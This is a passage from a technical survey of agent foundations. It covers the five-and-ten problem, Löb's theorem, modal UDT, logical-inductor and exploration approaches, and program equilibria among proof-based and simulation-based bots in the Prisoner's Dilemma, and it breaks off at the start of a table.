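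An agent that ignores proofs about its own action, on the grounds that there is always some chance it will do otherwise, can still end up taking the $5. Garrabrant's example is an agent with a twin that runs the same code. Each twin faces the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that its twin takes the $5. It doesn't ignore this proof, because the proof is about the twin, and the $10 then looks worthless. The agent can also prove that the twins will match, which makes the $10 look better. If the agent falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, as Garrabrant assumes, both twins take the $5 and the Löbian argument succeeds.

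Some rule like the chicken rule seems hard to avoid. Suppose an agent would not take an action even after finding a proof that it won't. PA can then prove "if it is provable that the agent won't take this action, it won't". By Löb's theorem, the agent won't take the action, however good the outcome would be. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reached a related conclusion for agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that such agents behave optimally.

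### Looking for the best outcome first

The proof-based agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe has no explicit chicken rule. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which the answer is yes.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent might begin by checking whether PA proves that taking the $5 pays 10. PA proves that taking the $5 pays 5, so if it also proved that it pays 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the agent would take the $5 once it found the proof that doing so pays 10, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists. The agent then checks whether PA proves that taking the $10 pays 10, finds that it does, and takes the $10.

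The order of the search matters because the agent acts on proofs that an action leads to a good outcome. A spurious proof that an action is bad can go uncontradicted because the agent avoids the action. But if the agent acts on a proof that an action is good, the antecedent is true and the proven outcome must follow. The search also implicitly includes the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then take that action, or another that provably leads to the best outcome.

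This protection disappears when the agent evaluates someone else's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt that looking for the logical consequences of "A() = *a*" is the right way to formalise counterpossible reasoning.

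Slepnev uses an even simpler problem in his slides. Someone asks an agent whether it would like some chocolate, and gives it chocolate if it says yes. Slepnev replaces the programs with two sentences of arithmetic. A is true if the agent says yes, and U is true if it gets chocolate:

- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

So the agent says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. PA proves this from the first line, so both sentences are true.

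Now suppose the agent gets chocolate if and only if it says no, so that U ↔ ¬A. "A → U" is then equivalent to "not A", so the agent says yes if and only if PA proves that it says no. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this, so the agent says no and gets the chocolate. "The agent says no" is therefore equivalent to "PA does not prove that the agent says no". This is the kind of sentence Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems, which is true but unprovable in PA if PA is consistent.

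Modal UDT is the best-outcome-first procedure written in provability logic, a small formal language in which □ means "PA proves". The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) introduces it with a world program that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. According to Slepnev, the modal version is equivalent to the version in PA and to programs with a provability oracle, and "almost" equivalent to programs that search for proofs up to a fixed size. Provability logic is also decidable, so a program can always compute what a modal agent will do, whereas no program can decide for every sentence of PA whether PA proves it.

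### Fair problems

No agent can do well on every problem, since a world program could give no reward to agents that search for proofs. Claims that modal UDT is optimal therefore concern fair problems, also called extensional problems, in which any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A problem is provably fair if provability logic can prove that it is fair. The five-and-ten problem is provably fair, and so is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor calls A().

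An earlier theorem showed that for every provably fair problem, there is a true statement that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets modal UDT get the best outcome available. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves the stronger result that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on any provably fair problem, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

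If the rival takes action *i* and gets outcome *j*, then on a fair problem anyone who takes *i* gets *j*. The proof system can therefore prove "if I take *i*, I get *j*". Modal UDT works down from the best outcome, so it will either find this proof and take *i* or have already found something at least as good.

A comment on the post replaces the specially chosen axiom about each problem with a sufficiently strong consistency axiom. The first axiom in this series is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. The theorem should also hold for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken.

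However, the strength of the axiom still depends on the problem, and no single modal decision theory is optimal on every fair problem. For any such theory, one can construct a problem that computes the theory's action and gives the best outcome only to agents that take a different one. The problem is fair because two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. But the theory gets the second-best outcome, while a simple agent that always takes the other action gets the best.

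Unfair problems are harder for modal agents. Consider two games in which an agent presses a left or a right button. In one, a predictor pays out only if PA proves that the agent presses left, and in the other, only if PA proves that the agent presses right. These games are unfair because two agents can press the same button and get different payoffs, if PA proves what one of them does but not the other. An agent that always presses left wins the first game, and one that always presses right wins the second, but no modal agent can win both.

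A modal agent learns about a game only from what PA proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get the same answers in both games and press the same button. PA can prove this. To win both games, an agent would have to provably press left in one and provably press right in the other. PA would then prove that the choices differ, and therefore that PA is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

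The payout rule in these games is not especially strange, because a predictor who reasons about an agent instead of running it may well act on what she can prove. Slepnev called a problem "fair" if the relevant conditionals have easy proofs. He thought that he and his colleagues had a good enough account of fair problems but none of even slightly unfair ones.

### The same problem for an agent that estimates

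An estimating agent could avoid proofs and compare its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 with its expected payoff given that it takes the $10. But if it is certain that it won't take the $10, it is again conditioning on an event of probability zero. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code will always have this problem, because it is certain of every logical truth, including what it will do.

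Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it helps to say an agent can never be completely certain of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. They imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, with many other bad consequences, so it goes left. The probability of each outcome given that it goes right is well defined, but it describes what happens in a malfunction. If this is the agent's whole reason for always going left, it has made a mistake.

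Garrabrant argues in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent using a logical inductor doesn't do better, even though it doesn't know its choice in advance. The first obstacle is that an agent doesn't observe what would have followed from actions it didn't take. (The second concerns agents that would do better not to act on the result of a computation.) His agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It takes the $5 if the inductor's expected utility given that choice is strictly higher than given the $10, and otherwise takes the $10.

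Garrabrant describes an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader buys conditional contracts, which lapse if their condition turns out to be false. It bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the $5, and it bets that taking the $10 would pay less. The other traders don't have enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 lapsed, so it loses nothing and can sustain the wrong estimate indefinitely by making the same bets each day.

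This resembles the module in the previous section, whose wrong estimate for one-boxing was never tested against evidence. Unlike that module, a logical inductor is a fully specified procedure with proved guarantees, but traders still cannot profit from correcting a price if bets at that price never pay out.

Readers disagreed about how much this example shows. One argued that the approximation is at fault, since agents with a halting oracle solve the problem. Another agreed that an inductor would take the $10 if it were modified to assign probability 1 to everything already proved and to respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what each action pays, and the modification doesn't help there.

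*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) raises a more serious objection, arguing that the standard logical inductor has a Löbian loophole that invalidates Garrabrant's proof. (Troll Bridge is a problem in which spurious reasoning misleads an agent that uses probabilities.) The estimating agent might still take the $5, however, because the post also suggests that the order in which proofs arrive could make any given inductor settle on either bill. Garrabrant's construction may be wrong in detail, but neither post gives a reason to expect the agent to take the $10 reliably.

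### Exploring at random

One repair is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, with some small probability ε. This gives it evidence about the $10, and Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction of about ε of its choices. The agent must not be able to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, in which the agent does something else if it is too sure what it will do.

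Exploration can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, because some actions, such as shutting itself off, are irreversible. Garrabrant mentions an agent that almost never explores but learns from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works only if nothing else in the environment also learns from those worlds. Otherwise, someone might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

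Taking an action at random can also have different results from taking it as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might benefit the guard, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

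Garrabrant makes this point formally by changing the payoffs. The agent now gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if the inductor expects it to take the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. The prediction stays the same whichever bill the agent picks while exploring, so the $10 always looks better. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and loses the larger reward. Its estimates are now accurate for random choices, but it uses them to make predictable ones. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says a true source of private randomness in effect lets an agent implement causal decision theory.

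Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make testing a requirement of rationality. Their agents face decision problems repeatedly. Roughly, each agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict. "Take the $10 and get $10" is such a hypothesis, and it would pass every test in the plain five-and-ten problem. The requirement doesn't constrain a choice that an agent makes only once.

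### Taylor's conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor found a way to get some of the benefit of exploration without exploring. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, she observes that the belief "I always take the $5" is extremely unstable. If the agent gives any nonzero probability to taking the $10, its conditional estimates are perfect and it prefers the $10.

Taylor's evidential agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether the probability of one event given another is above or below a given number. The events can include the outputs of programs that consult the oracle, so its answers must be accurate about a world that depends on those answers. When the condition has probability zero, any answer would count as accurate, so Taylor requires the oracle to be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles under which every possible set of answers has some chance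 of occurring. Conditions that have probability zero in the limit then have positive probability under these inaccurate oracles.

Taylor proves that with any oracle of this kind, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. For every oracle in the sequence of nearby oracles, the agent has some chance of taking each bill, so there is a definite answer to which one pays more. She compares the method to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, which tests a strategy by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes.

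Taylor's agents originally chose between only two actions, so she handled three by splitting the decision between two agents. She later found a serious problem with this. Suppose the first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can choose a payoff of 1/2 or 1. In one stable outcome, the first agent passes control and the second always chooses 1/2, because it believes that if it chose 1, the first would have taken 0. The first agent never takes 0 in the limit, but along the sequence of nearby oracles it can be more likely to take 0 when the second chooses 1, which is enough to deter the second from choosing 1. So conditioning on tiny mistakes can also give misleading estimates, depending on which mistakes tend to occur together.

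### Whether proof is to blame

Informally, the five-and-ten problem hardly seems to need a theory. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at it from outside. We describe a world with a gap where the agent goes, imagine putting different agents into the gap, and see which one gets more money. An agent inside the world has no such gap. Its own choice is another fact about the world, which it may be able to deduce.

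In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a reader called Shmi argues that an agent that has worked out that it takes the $10 doesn't need to consider the $5, because anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov asks what the agent should do if its analysis concludes that it takes the $5. If the analysis can affect the decision, the agent needs a response to each possible result, and one response to "$5" is to take the $10 anyway. The situation in which the analysis gave "$5" would then turn out to be impossible, which is how the chicken rule works.

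People can also have absurd beliefs about actions they don't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who is sure of taking the $10 and thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. This belief is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better one. It seems hard for a person to get into that position, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know how people avoid it. They use the example because it is confusing even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will take the $5.

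The part of the problem that depends on Löb's theorem also arises outside PA. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the theorem for any agent that can form sentences about its own beliefs, provided the agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy meet these conditions, and they become inconsistent once they include sentences about the agent's own beliefs. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. A reasoner that doesn't see every consequence of its beliefs may avoid it as well.

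Garrabrant's inductor example requires only an agent that avoids an action because of a low estimate and gets no evidence about the action while avoiding it. It doesn't use Löb's theorem, and any agent that decides by comparing its own estimates can get into this position. The problem is worse for a proof-based agent, because avoiding the action makes the conditional that discouraged it true, so even perfect knowledge of the facts wouldn't correct the agent. But proof also allows the best-outcome-first search, which solves the five-and-ten problem without exploration, provided PA is sound and the agent has an oracle.

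## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem, which leads an agent to take the smaller sum in the five-and-ten problem, can also lead both players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

Suppose each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could get more by submitting a different one.

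J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had already described a cooperative example in the 1980s. Their program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A second CliqueBot therefore gets 2 against it, while any other program gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against either of them.

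Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to the code of one of two CliqueBots is enough to make both defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy its move, but if the opponent does the same, each program runs the other forever.

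### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Slepnev first studied the program in an unpublished draft, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) built a general theory around it.

CooperateBot always cooperates, and PA has a short proof of this, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

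A match between two FairBots is harder to predict. If each finds a proof that the other cooperates, both cooperate and both proofs are correct. If neither finds a proof, both defect, which also seems consistent. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and none gave a correct argument at first. Most expected each program to wait for the other until the search ran out.

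The two programs cooperate even if they are written differently, as long as PA can verify that each follows FairBot's rule. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B has a proof, so PA proves □B → A. In the same way, PA proves □A → B.
2. Combining these, PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). That is, if both statements are provable, both are true.
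3. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From steps 3 and 2, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.
6. PA therefore proves A and proves B. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

The proof uses only the fact that a successful search leads to cooperation, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs cooperate. Some people expect an endless wait because they imagine each program working through the other's search step by step, but the proof doesn't require this.

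FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots are in program equilibrium.

The guarantee requires the proof system to be sound, and consistency alone is not enough. Suppose a variant of FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent if PA is, but the extra axiom is false. Suppose also that the variant's opponent cooperates if PA proves that 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The variant uses the false axiom to prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects.

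Barasz and colleagues show that this variant still cooperates with a FairBot that searches in PA plus the axiom "PA is *consistent*", even though the two systems contradict each other. Both contain PA, which is enough for the Löbian argument. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages.

However, FairBot doesn't cooperate with every program that cooperates with it. Consider a program that cooperates unless PA proves that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program always cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, so FairBot defects against it.

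### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. It admits FairBot, but only because PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this check. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. PA can't prove that any such search fails, because if PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed. PA+1 can prove that FairBot's search fails, because PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent.

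PA can prove that FairBot passes this second test, so PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if they can prove that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, as before, both do. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. The table shows each row program's move against each column program, assuming that the formal systems are sound.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
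|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **FairBot** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **PrudentBot** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like a check on how its opponent treats a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program's move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's move against it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

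Defecting against CooperateBot isn't obviously an improvement, since exploiting an opponent that always cooperates seems unkind. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by spreading it. The example appeals to a verdict intuition, and it works because we don't care about viruses. If we cared about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

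### Why no program is best

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but it does worse against some opponents outside it. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so no program can do best against every opponent. Similarly, no modal decision theory does best on every fair problem.

Barasz and colleagues looked for a more modest kind of optimality among modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it treats two programs differently even when they provably always make the same moves.

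Restricting the field in this way doesn't remove the problem. If two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other. One such opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates only with programs that PrudentBot's second condition rules out.

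Requiring that no modal agent can exploit the program doesn't help much either. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, so a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit it. But JustBot and FairBot behave identically, so no modal agent can tell them apart, and JustBot is as safe as FairBot by this standard.

A modal agent can also fail to achieve mutual cooperation with an opponent that is willing to cooperate, because the opponent is too complicated for it. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly "slow" FairBots, each relying on a stronger consistency assumption than the last. They state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow FairBot in the series.

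They suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, because nobody should expect to meet a naturally arising TrollBot or JustBot. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which opponents exist, and they say they don't know how to formalise it.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above is not computable, because no program can decide in general whether PA proves a statement. Critch replaces it with FairBotₖ, which searches only for proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none. This program always halts, but proving that two copies cooperate requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

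Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In its simplest form, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

If the formal system proves that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

To apply the theorem, let *p*(*k*) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for such a proof, they defect.

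The theorem works because one general proof can cover all large values of *k*. As in the original argument, Critch constructs a self-referential statement, which now depends on *k*. His general proof of this statement has a fixed length. Adapting it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing down *k*, which takes about log *k* characters in binary. The adapted proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit *k*, and eventually fits within it.

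The formal system must also be able to verify its own proofs without using too many characters. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the number of characters needed to be proportional to the length of the proof being verified.

Critch extends the result to a wider class of programs that he calls "G-fair". A G-fair program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its search limit increases with the length of the opponent's code. If the limit increases fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once both have large enough values of *k*, even if the programs aren't copies and their values of *k* differ.

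None of this establishes how large *k* has to be. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak formal system and tabulating the smallest *k* at which two given programs cooperate. If that threshold were astronomically large, the theorem would still be true, but nobody could build the programs it describes.

### What a computer has checked

Proofs about programs that search for proofs about each other are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the version of the theory in which proof lengths are limited, using Lean, a proof assistant whose small central program verifies every step. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents, only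 Lean, the logic library the formalisation uses, and ten definitions that specify what the theorems are about.

They fix a formal system S and prove that it can verify its own proofs efficiently enough. Their bound on the resources this takes is a polynomial of degree 16, much worse than the proportional growth Critch expected, but still good enough for the bounded Löb theorem. The cooperation of two copies of FairBotₖ, which they call DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), is therefore a theorem about S that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about S's efficiency.

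They also found a mistake in earlier work by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. With a large enough search limit, the program defects against everyone. If it finds a proof of this conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists. The proof is spurious, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, and does not depend on the opponent's behaviour.

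#### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when CupodBot and DupocBot play each other with the same search limit.

Duclaux and colleagues settle this for S by swapping the two moves. S has a name for each move, and its axioms treat the two names symmetrically. Exchanging the names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so exchanging them throughout two programs reverses both programs' moves.

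Swapping cooperation and defection turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other, so it produces the same match with the players in opposite seats. If both made the same move, the swap would make both play the opposite move, but the same two programs can't do both. They must therefore make different moves. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the search limit.

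CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program finds a proof of the other's move, because none exists within the limit. The argument also depends on how S represents moves. If S coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping the moves might change the length of a proof, and the result wouldn't follow from this argument.

#### Pairings that remain open

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which makes 78 pairings if each program also plays itself. They settle 69 of these pairings, and the other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be.

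One of the nine pairs DupocBot with a program that defects only if its opponent is literally CupodBot. This program searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, finds none against DupocBot, and so cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and such a proof must show that the opponent's own search of length *k* fails.

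Proving that a proof search fails may take more characters than the search allowed. For example, a program could search for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system proves only true statements, so the search fails and the program defects. It is therefore true that the program defects against itself, but no proof of this fits within the limit.

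For any particular *n*, S can prove the statement "no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction" by checking every proof up to that length, but nobody knows whether, in general, S has a proof of it that is only about *n* characters long. If DupocBot's search succeeds in the match above, S must have such a proof, and both programs cooperate. If the search fails, DupocBot defects while its opponent cooperates.

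This also affects PrudentBot. With unlimited searches, it could use PA+1 to show that an opponent's search had failed. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, both of its checks use S and the same limit *k*. This program exists and is unexploitable, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot depends on the same open question. We therefore don't yet know whether this bounded version keeps PrudentBot's main advantage over simply defecting.

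#### Which programs players would submit

In a program equilibrium, neither player gains by switching programs alone, but this doesn't mean that players will reach one. Duclaux and colleagues examined eight programs, with slightly different payoffs, and found equilibria in which both players always cooperate, equilibria in which both always defect, and one in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18.

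They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Assuming that the searches in the open pairings fail, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 959 reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. The results also depend on which programs are available. Adding two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot reduced the first figure from 100% to 97.5%.

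Some of the programs came from a 2013 LessWrong tournament in which entries could read their opponents' source code. A tournament rewards a high average score against whatever programs other people enter, and reading code may not help with that. If most entries were CooperateBots, for instance, DefectBot would score 3 in most of its matches, while FairBot would score 2.

### Running the opponent

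Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible for a proof-based program to prove anything about the move of an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. FairBot would then defect even if the opponent was going to cooperate. A program that simulates its opponent needs access to the opponent's code but doesn't need to understand it.

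Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot can simulate its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, so with ε = 0.1 the chain contains ten runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate.

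Because of the random step, a program that always defects against an ε-grounded FairBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. When ε is at most 1/2, this is no better than the 2 it could get by cooperating. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then in equilibrium, although neither is strictly unexploitable.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this simulator, G, also cooperates with the original proof-based FairBot, F. If F finds a proof that G cooperates, then F cooperates, and so does G, whether it cooperates at random or copies F. PA can therefore prove "if it is provable that G cooperates, then G cooperates". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that G cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

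G sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's original test. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that an opponent passes if it provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with G if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

Simulation becomes harder with more players. If a program runs each of two opponents with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the process may never finish.

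Running only one opponent's program, chosen at random, doesn't always work. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 for defecting. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may have been responding to a defection by player 3 in its own simulation, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

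Their solution uses a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the programs after removing some numbers from the start of the sequence, so that every simulated program has a smaller count. The simulations therefore can't nest deeper than the original count. The programs can also respond to a whole history of simulated moves instead of only the last one.

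This brings simulation close to what exact copying can achieve. Tennenholtz had used programs like CliqueBot to prove that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could obtain by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' programs can reach all such payoffs that give every player strictly more than this minimum.

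They prove that, without shared random numbers, no simulation-based approach can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes can be reached is still unknown. This limit doesn't prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their programs avoid it in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. The payoffs used here have this form, because defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and the other player's cooperation adds 2.

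### Fixed rules and agents that maximise

These are theorems about particular programs. FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so its rule would be the same even if mutual cooperation were worth nothing.

CupodBot makes it clearer that Löb's theorem doesn't favour cooperation. CupodBot follows FairBot's rule with the two moves exchanged, and two copies of it defect once *k* is large enough. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". In both cases, the theorem implies that the programs find a proof, and they then make the move their programmer chose for that outcome, which for FairBot is cooperation.

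A player who submits FairBot may well be maximising, but that doesn't require a new decision theory. The opponent's program reads the submission before moving, so the choice of program causally affects the opponent's move. A causal agent would therefore willingly submit FairBot against FairBot. Critch raises a different problem, about the programs' own moves. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so neither answer affects the other. Causal reasoning then seems to recommend printing "defect". But FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the outcome that makes defection tempting isn't available.

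This is a good reason to doubt causal reasoning about the printed answers, but it doesn't show what an updateless agent would do in FairBot's place. A proof-based UDT agent would choose based on what it could prove about the payoff of each move, and the theorem about two FairBots doesn't establish what that agent could prove.

Like the two button games in the previous section, a match between such an agent and FairBot is not a fair problem, because FairBot responds to whether PA *proves* that the agent cooperates. The optimality results for modal UDT therefore don't cover it.

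Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. People can read each other far less well. Governments and companies might be closer to the model, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply straightforwardly to them either.

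## The Prisoner's Dilemma between reasoners who are only similar

FairBot can cooperate with a stranger because it reads the stranger's code. Most players can't do this, and very few are exact copies of each other. But two players may still reason similarly, so each player's choice is evidence about the other's. Whether that justifies cooperating depends on how strong the evidence is.

### How much correlation cooperation needs

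In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, and *q* the probability that they cooperate if you defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/2.

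| | *p* | *q* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
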